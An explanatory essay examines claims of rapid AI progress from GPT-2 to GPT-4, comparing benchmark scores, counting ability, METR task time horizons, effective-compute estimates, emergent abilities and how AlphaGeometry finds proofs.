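# AI progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and what negotiation, deception and strategy games show about it

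## Which AI achievements are cited as proof of fast progress?

Between 2019 and 2024, artificial intelligence (AI) systems passed professional exams, predicted the shapes of proteins, negotiated with people in the board game Diplomacy and solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. In 2019, the best-known text-writing system could produce about a page of coherent prose on a good attempt. Writers on the future of AI often cite these results together as evidence of fast progress, and some infer that machines are reaching human skill at strategy. The results came from different kinds of systems and tests, and whether they support that inference depends heavily on those differences.

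### Language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text using a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, called parameters. During training, it receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure then shifts the parameters slightly so that the word that actually follows would have received a higher probability, and repeats this step many times. To write, the finished model picks a probable next word, adds it to the text and repeats.

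A network trained only to predict internet text well also picks up some ability to translate and answer questions, because the text contains translations and questions with their answers. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), rests on this reasoning. OpenAI trained GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, on 8 million web pages taken from links that Reddit users had rated well. GPT-2 set records on several language tests without any training for them, but still scored well below people. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7%, against a previous record of 63.7% and a human score of at least 92%. It trailed specialised programs at translation and summarisation. Its stories sometimes described fires burning under water, and even on familiar topics such as Brexit, only about half of its samples were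 reasonable.

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, using much the same method as for GPT-2 on a larger scale. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, compared with 40 for GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a model of this size could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many examples as the prompt would hold. The last score was the highest then recorded for any system working without reference documents, including those trained for the test. GPT-2 had shown little of this ability to learn from a prompt.

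OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) introduced a model that accepts images as well as text. After the usual training to predict text, OpenAI trained GPT-4 further on human judgements of its answers. The company did not disclose the model's size, training data or computing power, so readers cannot tell from the report how much larger GPT-4 was than GPT-3. On a simulated American bar exam, GPT-4 scored at about the 90th percentile of test-takers, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 at about the 10th. OpenAI described the exam results as human-level but said the model was less capable than people in many real-world situations.

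### General models and specialised systems

OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams, so on that test it was a general model, meaning a language model that people use for many tasks but that nobody built or trained for the one in question. A specialised system is a program built and trained for one task or game. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a clear example. AlphaFold uses a protein's amino acid sequence and related sequences to compute the positions of the protein's atoms in space, and it cannot do unrelated tasks such as taking a bar exam.

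Some specialised systems contain a language model, which makes the distinction easy to miss. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a Diplomacy player built at Meta that contains a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The team trained this model further on messages from about 40,000 human games and joined it to a separate planning module that chose the moves. AlphaGeometry also contains a language model, which learned only from computer-generated geometry (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*). People can also do part of a specialised system's work. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* explains that before DeepMind's AlphaProof attempted the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand into Lean, a formal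 language in which a computer can check proofs.

The milestones that writers on AI progress most often cite fall almost evenly between the two kinds.

| Date | System | Kind | What the test measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | General | Working out what pronouns refer to: 70.7% correct, people at least 92% | OpenAI |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | General | General-knowledge questions: 71.2% correct with examples in the prompt | Brown and colleagues |
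| May–July 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | Specialised | Blind prediction of protein structures: median error 0.96 ångström, next-best entry 2.8 | Jumper and colleagues |
| August–October 2022 | Cicero | Specialised | 40 games in an online Diplomacy league: top 10% of participants with more than one game | Bakhtin and colleagues |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | General | Simulated bar exam: about the 90th percentile of test-takers | OpenAI |
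| January 2024 | AlphaGeometry | Specialised | Olympiad-level geometry problems: 25 of 30 solved | Trinh and colleagues |
| July 2024 | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialised | Points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which two independent judges awarded under its rules | *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* |

An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 of them wide.

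### Two versions of one paper

The best-known short statement of the case for fast progress is in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, an October 2023 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. The paper is mainly about risks and policy, but it starts with a short section on progress, which opens with the sentence "In 2019, GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten." The paper then says that only four years later, AI systems could write software, generate photorealistic scenes and advise on intellectual topics.

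The sentence about counting has no citation, and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 reports no counting test. Bengio repeated the claim to a US Senate forum in December 2023, in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, and added that GPT-2 was the most advanced model of 2019. It was not the most advanced by size, since Brown and colleagues list models with 8 billion and 11 billion parameters from papers of the same year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* also bases its case on the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

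*Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), on 20 May 2024. It omits the sentence about counting and most of the paragraph around it. The section on progress now begins with "Present deep-learning systems still lack important capabilities". This caveat was already in the second paragraph of the 2023 text, almost word for word, and moved to the top because the text above it was cut, so the new opening is not a retreat from the earlier version.

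Other changes to the section alter the evidence more. The 2023 version described the rate of improvement as "staggering". The *Science* version replaced that word with figures showing that, each year, investment in training the leading models was tripling, AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. These figures measure what goes into AI systems. They give a reason to expect better systems, but they do not measure what any system can do. The comparison with GPT-2 was at least an attempt to describe that.

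The *Science* text also drops deception from a list of areas in which AI is making progress. The 2023 text lists "hacking, social manipulation, deception, and strategic planning", and cites one survey of agents built on language models and another of AI deception. The *Science* text keeps the other three items. The authors give no reason for the cut, but it may have been for space, since the later version spends far more of its length on governance. The University of Oxford's press release from the day of publication, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, makes a stronger claim than the paper. It describes AI as "already making rapid progress" in the same three domains, where the paper has only "making progress".

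Both versions claim that AI has already surpassed human abilities in narrow domains, namely strategy games and protein folding. The 2023 text cites three specialised systems: AlphaFold, a 2019 program for multiplayer poker, and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's victory came 22 years before GPT-2, so it can hardly be part of the four-year leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4. AlphaFold is an awkward example of surpassing human abilities because Jumper and colleagues compared it with laboratory measurements and rival programs, not with people.

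Bengio and colleagues ask readers to take seriously the possibility that developers will build generalist systems that outperform people across many critical domains "within this decade or the next". They do not claim that any system has human-level strategic skill.

### From fast progress to strategic skill

The stronger conclusion, that machines are reaching human skill at strategy, needs an argument with more steps:

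1. AI systems passed the milestones in quick succession.
2. The milestones cover many different domains.
3. Strategy is one of those domains.
4. So human-level strategic skill is near, or already here.

A system is *human-level* at a task when it scores as well as a stated group of people under stated conditions. The phrase has no definite meaning without the group and conditions, since a score higher than most beginners' may be lower than every expert's. Brown and colleagues warned that a model trained for a particular benchmark (a fixed test for comparing systems) may reach a nominally human-level score that exaggerates its ability at the underlying task. The model can exploit accidental patterns in the training examples that do not hold elsewhere.

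*Strategic skill* is the ability to reach one's goals when the outcome also depends on what other agents believe and do. A chess player or a union negotiator needs it, but a student answering an exam question does not, because the question stays the same whatever the student does.

*Deception* is behaviour that gains something by causing others to hold false beliefs, whether or not the system has human-like intentions. A poker program deceives in this sense when it bets heavily on a weak hand and so gets an opponent with a stronger hand to fold. A language model that gets a date wrong also misleads its reader, but the error is a mistake rather than deception if the model gains nothing from it.

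Measuring the speed of progress requires results from the same test at two dates. Counting to ten and passing the bar exam are different tests, so comparing them can give an impression of speed but not a rate. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did take the same exams, and the gains were real but uneven. GPT-4 did much better on the bar exam, but OpenAI placed both models below the 5th percentile in Codeforces programming contests. There is even less evidence for strategy games. The results in chess in 1997, poker in 2019 and Diplomacy in 2022 came from three unrelated programs playing different games, so they don't form a single trend.

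The table covers many domains partly because it combines separate programs, none of which can do another's job. If a single system did well in many domains, that would be some reason to expect it to do well in the next one. The separate programs do share techniques, above all large neural networks and heavy computation, so their successes suggest that the same techniques would work on strategy as well. That is a reasonable expectation about what research teams could build next, but it is weaker than a claim about the skill of any existing system. It also leaves open how much special data and engineering each new domain would take.

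Whether AI has mastered strategy depends on which games count. Of the seven results in the table, only Cicero's came from a contest in which other agents pursued their own goals. The older victories were in purely adversarial games such as chess and poker, where communication has no value, as Bakhtin and colleagues point out. Outside games, much strategy consists of communicating to find allies, make promises and judge whether other people will keep theirs. The third step therefore needs results from games against people in which players talk and can gain by cooperating.

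The conclusion makes two claims, and they call for different evidence. To show that human-level strategic skill is already here, one would have to name the people whom the system matches and then show that its skill carries over from the game to other situations. To show that it is near, one needs a method of forecasting. OpenAI had such a method for a different quantity. Before GPT-4 had finished training, the company predicted its final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by fitting a curve to much smaller models:

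*L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*

Here *C* is the computing power used in training, *a* and *b* are constants from the fit, and *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes. The curve proved accurate, although the smallest models used to fit it had 10,000 times less computing power than GPT-4. A similar method accurately predicted the share of problems GPT-4 would solve on part of a standard coding test. Other abilities were harder to predict. On a task named Hindsight Neglect, larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The report has no curve for bargaining or bluffing, so anyone forecasting strategic skill has to assume that it will follow the general improvement in language models.

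## What could GPT-4 do that GPT-2 could not?

Language models improved more at some abilities than at others between 2019 and 2023. Counting is the best-known example of this progress because Bengio and colleagues opened their 2023 paper with it, but the evidence on counting is thin and progress has been slow. Models improved much more on exams and timed tasks.

### Counting to ten

Nobody appears to have tested whether GPT-2 could count to ten. The closest evidence is a list of animals it wrote for Janelle Shane, who blogs about the mistakes of neural networks. She gave it the words "My 10 favorite animals are: 1." The model numbered its first five animals correctly, then numbered the next three 3, 4 and 5. Aschenbrenner (2024) cites this list in *Situational Awareness* to support his statement that GPT-2 "could barely count to 5 without getting tripped up". He does not mention that Shane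 used the smallest of the four versions of GPT-2, which had 117 million parameters, while the largest had 1.5 billion. Bengio and colleagues may have had the same list in mind when they wrote about GPT-2's counting.

GPT-2 does better in other samples. AI Weirdness' *GPT-2*, another post on Shane's blog, has five numbered lists. The numbering is correct up to 18 in a list of medals, 13 in a list of cake ingredients, and 11 and 10 in two lists of animals. A list of wedding anniversaries gets to the 30th year but skips the 8th, 26th and 28th. Shane picked the lists for amusement, and the prompt supplied the openings of all but one, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. But they suggest that GPT-2 could often number a list to ten and sometimes failed. That fits the 2023 paper's wording, which includes "reliably", better than Aschenbrenner's version.

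To number a list, a model only needs to find the last number and recite the next. Counting unnumbered items is harder because the model must keep a running total. Counting the letters in a word adds another problem, because language models do not receive letters. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words and fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. GPT-4's tokeniser cuts *strawberry* into *str*, *aw* and *berry*, so the model receives three numbers. These numbers do not show that *str* contains one *r* and *berry* contains two, so the model must have learned the spelling of each fragment from other text.

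The network's design also makes counting difficult. Text passes through a fixed number of layers, 48 in the largest GPT-2 and 96 in GPT-3, before the model produces the next token, so the model has the same number of steps to count 500 items as 5, whereas a person takes more steps for a longer list. Within a layer, the network takes weighted averages of information from earlier tokens, and the average of 500 identical items is the same as the average of 5. The model can still infer the total indirectly, for example from the weight given to a marker at the start of the text. If the marker and *n* items are weighted equally, the marker's share is 1/(*n* + 1). This share drops from 9.1% to 8.3% between 10 and 11 items but only from 0.99% to 0.98% between 100 and 101, so counting long lists requires far more precision.

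Writing out intermediate steps helps the model partly get around this, because each new token gives it another pass through all its layers. For example, the model can spell out a word and number each letter.

Models released in 2025 and 2026 can count to ten, but they still make the same kinds of mistakes. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight fairly small models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, could count the characters in a word. Without written reasoning, the models answered correctly for 97.7% of English words that formed a single token and 46.2% of those that took six or more. With reasoning, the figures were 100% and 75%. Words with more tokens also have more letters, so this drop does not prove that tokenisation causes the errors. Random strings of the same lengths are a better comparison, because tokenisers cut them into smaller pieces, averaging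 1.9 characters against 3.2 for English. Across the benchmark's tasks, 25 comparisons showed a statistically clear difference, and the models did better on the random strings in 23.

Tokenisation is only part of the explanation. *CharBench* (2025) also tested models on counting how often a letter occurs in a word, and found that accuracy depended more on the number of occurrences than on how the tokeniser split the word.

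Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested counting without requiring spelling. They gave 205 models strings of one repeated item, such as the letter *a* separated by commas, and measured the length up to which each model usually returned the exact count. The median limit was 50 items. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and the best model reached 627. Changing the separator cut one leading model's limit from 89 to 19.

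Dai and Fan tested 77 models with and without written reasoning. The median change in performance was zero, although reasoning took 224 times as many tokens. They attribute this to the items being all alike, so a model can note that it has reached 40 but cannot find the 40th item again. Passing the string to a computer program may not help either, because the two models they asked to copy it could do so exactly only up to a few hundred items.

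Between the earliest and latest release years in the study, the median counting limit rose 1.6-fold, while the amount of text that models accept grew about 80-fold. Counting has improved far less than most of what people use language models for, so it is an odd measure of fast progress.

### Scores on the same tests

Three benchmarks allow a fairer comparison because researchers have tested more than one GPT model on each. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a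 set of school arithmetic word problems. The scores below come from these papers and OpenAI's GPT-4 report, except for GPT-4's score on MATH, which comes from Aschenbrenner.

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 32.4%, after further training | 43.9% | 70.0% | 86.4% | Crowdworkers 34.5%; specialists about 90% (estimate) |
| GSM8K | – | About 33%, after further training | 57.1% | 92.0% | – |
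| MATH | 6.9%, after further training | 5.2% | – | 42.5% | A computer science PhD student about 40%; a triple Olympiad gold medallist 90% |
| Simulated bar exam | – | – | About 10th percentile | About 90th percentile | – |

The columns are not strictly comparable. GPT-2 scores higher than GPT-3 on MATH, but the researchers had trained GPT-2 further on mathematics, while GPT-3 had only a few examples in its prompt. On GSM8K, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, and OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's practice problems in its training data. This gave GPT-4 practice at the same kind of problem, but it is not contamination (test material in the training data), because the practice problems were not the test questions.

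Even so, such differences are too small to explain the gain. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU. GPT-2 scored about 7 points above that, and GPT-4 about 61 points above it. On MATH, GPT-4 did about as well as the one PhD student the researchers tested, who did not especially like mathematics.

OpenAI published professional and academic exam results only for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they don't cover the whole four-year gain from GPT-2. The improvement between those two models varied widely by subject. GPT-4 rose from about the 40th percentile to the 88th on the American law school admission test, and from about the 25th to the 80th on the quantitative part of the main graduate admission test. On the writing part of the graduate test, both models scored at about the 54th percentile. Both scored 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American high school students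 take at the end of a college-level course. On the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for students up to about age 16, GPT-3.5 scored 36 out of 150 and GPT-4 scored 30, both below the 37.5 awarded for a blank paper.

The percentiles also depend on who GPT-4 is compared with. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, pointed out that the 90th-percentile figure was based on February sittings, which attract many people who failed the previous July. Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among people taking the exam for the first time and about the 48th among those who passed.

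### The length of task a model can finish

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts old and new models on a single scale. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks and recorded how long they took. It had each model attempt the tasks several times, then fitted a curve to the results, which one can write as

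*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *P*(*t*) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is one half. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. On tasks that it completes, the model is usually several times faster than a person.

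METR published the first version of the series in March 2025. When METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228, it kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The figures for the two Claude models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | About 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | About 9 seconds |
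| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours |

The horizon grew about 150-fold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, doubling roughly every seven months. It grew by almost the same factor again in the next three years or so, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6.

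The same proportional increase in time horizon does not always mean the same improvement in ability, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. A rise in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon is about five minutes, which is in the range where a modest gain in ability lengthens the horizon considerably.

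Estimates of the longest time horizons are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The pace of the trend is better established than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the series to include uncertainty in the human times. A plausible systematic error in those times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

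In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker where the work called for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

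The tasks behind METR's time horizons are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. METR points out that most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no automatic score. A long horizon is good evidence of skill at software work, but it doesn't measure how well a model handles an opponent who is trying to outwit it, because the tasks don't include one.

### Where the gain came from

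Aschenbrenner attributes the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to three causes: more computing power, better algorithms, and "unhobbling", which means changes that let a model use what it has already learned. He combines the first two into "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A new algorithm that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation counts as a tenfold increase in effective compute. In the essay, he measures everything in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

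Aschenbrenner takes his estimates of computing power from Epoch AI, a research group. Training GPT-2 took about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> arithmetic operations, GPT-3 about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, and GPT-4 between 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. He rounds the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to 2 orders of magnitude and the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to between 1.5 and 2, for a total of 3.5 to 4. Dividing the GPT-4 estimates by the GPT-2 estimate gives a factor of 2,000 to 10,000, or 3.3 to 4 orders of magnitude, so his rounding slightly raises the lower end.

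The essay puts algorithms at another 1 to 2 orders of magnitude. Its starting point is research by Epoch AI, which found that the computation needed for a given performance had fallen by about half an order of magnitude a year. Four years at that rate make 2. But OpenAI built GPT-3 largely by scaling up GPT-2's method, and finished the main training of GPT-4 in 2022, so Aschenbrenner allows that only about two years of progress may count, which makes 1. The sum is then

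(3.5 to 4) + (1 to 2) = 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude,

or an increase in effective compute of between about 30,000 and 1,000,000 times.

The figure for algorithms is the weaker of the two, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-4. Aschenbrenner supports it partly with prices. GPT-4's launch price was about the same as GPT-3's, even though GPT-4 was far more capable, which suggests that OpenAI had found more efficient methods. But prices also depend on profit margins and on savings that make a model cheaper to run but not to train, and Aschenbrenner calls his own price-based calculation naive.

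Unhobbling is not in the sum because no common unit covers it. One example is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. Aschenbrenner cites an OpenAI experiment in which people liked the answers of a small model trained this way as much as those of a model more than 100 times larger without this training. The experiment measured preference rather than ability. Human feedback made GPT-4 much easier to use, but it barely changed the average score on the multiple-choice parts of its exams, which OpenAI's GPT-4 report gives as 73.7% before the training and 74.0% after.

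Other changes had larger effects on what models could do. A model that must answer a mathematics problem immediately has only one pass through its layers to find the first token of the answer. If it writes out its steps, it can build on each intermediate result. Aschenbrenner estimates that this improves performance on mathematics and reasoning by more than a tenfold increase in effective compute would. Tools such as web browsers and programs that run code also help, as do longer prompts, which could hold about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 and up to 32,000 in GPT-4. On an early set of METR's tasks, the base version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time. Further training raised the success rate to 20% at release, and better training, tools and supporting software raised it to close to 40% by 2024, using the same base model.

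Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. GPT-5.5, released in 2026, could answer half of the questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019. METR's time horizons, for models allowed to write out their reasoning and use tools, doubled nearly twice as fast and had reached hours by 2025. The two studies used different tasks, so the gap between their results is only a rough guide to how much written reasoning and tools help. Still, it is consistent with Aschenbrenner's view that a large part of recent progress has come from letting models use their abilities more fully.

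Effective compute, like the investment figures in the *Science* paper, measures only what goes into a model. To relate it to intelligence, Aschenbrenner needed a second scale and used school levels.

### Preschooler and high-school student

The essay compares GPT-2 with a preschooler, GPT-3 with a child in elementary school and GPT-4 with a bright high-school student. It bases the first two comparisons on what impressed people at the time, such as GPT-2's ability to string a few plausible sentences together. For GPT-4 it also has test results: the model did better than the vast majority of high-school students on "everything from AP exams to the SAT". Aschenbrenner then argues that a similar increase in effective compute should bring a similar leap in ability, from the high-school student to the expert. (How that forecast fared is a matter for a later section.)

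Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique for the website Lawfare, argues that machines and people have such different strengths that placing both on a single scale hides the important differences. High-school students can do many jobs that the models of 2024 could not, including driving a car and serving a car dealership's customers without an embarrassing failure. They would also be very unlikely to invent court cases for a legal brief or recommend glue to thicken pizza sauce, as AI systems had done. But few students could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter.

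A language model that handles text and images was never built to drive, so its inability to drive is little evidence of how well it reasons. The invented court cases are a stronger objection, because they occurred in just the kind of work people were using the models to do. Aschenbrenner answers that GPT-4 already had most of the necessary intelligence and that its remaining failures came mainly from hobbling. This is hard to test, because one can blame almost any failure on a missing tool or type of training until somebody supplies it.

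The exam results do not fully support the comparison with a bright student either. GPT-4 scored at about the 89th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, the main American college admission test, and at about the 93rd on reading and writing. But it scored 2 out of 5 in English literature, between the 8th and 22nd percentiles, and 30 points on the AMC 10, between the 6th and 12th. Few students with such high SAT scores would do so badly on the other two exams.

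The comparison to a preschooler fits GPT-2 no better. In one of the samples that Aschenbrenner reproduces, GPT-2 wrote a semi-coherent paragraph about the American Civil War, which no preschooler could do. But on Shane's blog, it included maize in a list of favourite animals, a mistake most four-year-olds would not make.

Aschenbrenner concedes that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed". His ranking is accurate in that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3, and GPT-3 better than GPT-2, on nearly every general test, but the analogy can mislead readers about untested abilities. Children's abilities tend to grow together, so someone who hears that a 17-year-old got top marks in calculus can safely assume that the student can also keep a secret, haggle over a price and notice when a friend is lying. GPT-4's abilities did not develop together in that way, so only tests of bargaining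 or deception can show how well it bargains or deceives.

Models' abilities are still uneven, even though models have overcome the particular failures on Kannegieter's list. METR expects current models' time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Newsroom America reports that developers have made large gains in coding and mathematics by rewarding models for answers that a computer can check, a method that is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to appear.

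### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that performance often does not rise smoothly with computing power. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Addition was one of their examples. Brown and colleagues had found that a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 10% of the time, while the full model, with 175 billion, was right 80% of the time. The pattern was similar on MMLU, where the 13-billion version scored 26%, hardly better than guessing, and the full model scored 43.9%.

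Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the way of scoring often creates the jump. Suppose that a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability *p*, and that the digits are independent. If the answer has *n* digits and earns a mark only when all of them are right, the model's score is

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

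| Accuracy per digit | Score on 5-digit answers | Score on 10-digit answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

When a model's accuracy per digit rises from 60% to 80%, that is a large improvement, but its score on ten-digit answers stays low. When accuracy per digit rises from 80% to 99%, the score rises from 11% to 90%. Someone who saw only the ten-digit scores in the right-hand column would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

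Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, performance rose steadily with model size. Tests with more questions also showed that small models which had seemed to score zero did a little better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under only two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

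The formula explains only part of the jump, though. If we treat the answer to a three-digit sum as three independent digits, a score of 80% implies an accuracy of about 93% per digit, and a score of 10% implies about 46%. Accuracy per digit therefore at least doubled between the two versions of GPT-3, which is less dramatic than a rise from under 10% to 80% but still a large step. Wei and colleagues had considered the effect of strict scoring, but thought it an incomplete explanation because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer.

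Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. An accountant has no use for a sum with nine correct digits out of ten, so for practical purposes the sudden rise in the right-hand column is real. Accuracy per digit is more useful to a forecaster because it gives earlier warning. OpenAI used the same idea when it predicted GPT-4's results on coding problems from those of smaller models, working with the logarithm of the success rate. Since log *p*<sup>*n*</sup> equals *n* × log *p*, taking the logarithm turns the steep curve back into a gentle one. But researchers have to know in advance which finer measure to follow, and for many abilities nobody has found one.

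Some sharp changes also can't be explained by the scoring alone. In Dai and Fan's experiment, a count is right or wrong as a whole. If a model with a limit of 50 items made independent slips, each item would have about a 98.6% chance of going right, and accuracy, given by *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, would fall gradually from 80% at about 16 items to 20% at about 116. In the actual results, accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% within a tenth of the limit, or about five items for such a model. Small independent errors cannot produce so steep a drop, so something in the models' method of counting must break down at that length. This change depends on the length of the task, while Wei and colleagues were concerned with the size of the model, but it shows that an all-or-nothing score can sometimes reflect a real, abrupt change in performance.

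Strategy games also usually have all-or-nothing scores. Suppose a player wins a 30-turn game only by avoiding a bad mistake on every turn. A player with a 90% chance of avoiding one on each turn wins about 4% of games, and a player with a 99% chance wins about 74%. A fairly small improvement in a model's decisions could therefore take it from losing almost every game to winning most of them, and researchers who recorded only wins and losses would have little warning.

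## What do the Olympiad mathematics and AlphaFold results show?

GPT-4 scored lower on the AMC 10 mathematics contest than a blank answer sheet would have, so the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) was far beyond it. Olympiad contestants try to solve six problems over two 4.5-hour sessions and must prove their answers. Trinh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to prove 30 geometry problems from past Olympiads. It proved none, although the solutions are public and may have been in its training data. AlphaGeometry, which they built for such problems, proved 25. They published that result in January 2024, and by July 2026 language models were getting full marks on the whole contest.

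### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

Much of a geometry proof is routine deduction. AlphaGeometry leaves this part to a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules to the known facts until it finds nothing new. Most of the rules have the form "if X, then Y", where X might be that two lines are both parallel to a third. The engine also does algebra with angles, lengths and ratios. It turns an equality of ratios, such as AB/CD = EF/GH, into a linear equation by taking logarithms:

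log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH

It can then solve many such equations together and read off any new equalities.

The engine gets stuck when a proof needs a point that the problem does not mention. For example, to show that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, a person might mark D, the midpoint of BC, and join it to A. This splits the triangle into two smaller ones with sides of the same lengths, so the angles must match. The engine cannot choose D by deduction, because one could add infinitely many points to the diagram. AlphaGeometry therefore includes a small language model, with 151 million parameters, that proposes constructions. The engine runs again after each proposal, until it reaches the conclusion or the program hits its limit of 16 rounds.

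Few geometry proofs exist in a computer-readable form, so Trinh and colleagues used the engine to make the training data. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions, let the engine deduce what it could from each, and traced every deduced fact back to the conditions it depended on. If the proof of a fact used a point that the fact did not involve, that point became an example of a useful construction. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million proofs, 9 million of which contained such a construction. None of the 30 test problems appeared among the 100 million proofs.

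The engine alone solved 14 of the 30 problems. It solved 15 when GPT-4 suggested constructions, 18 when it used rules of thumb written by people, and 25 when it used AlphaGeometry's own language model. GPT-4, a leading general model, therefore added one solved problem, while AlphaGeometry's small model, trained on suitable data, added 11.

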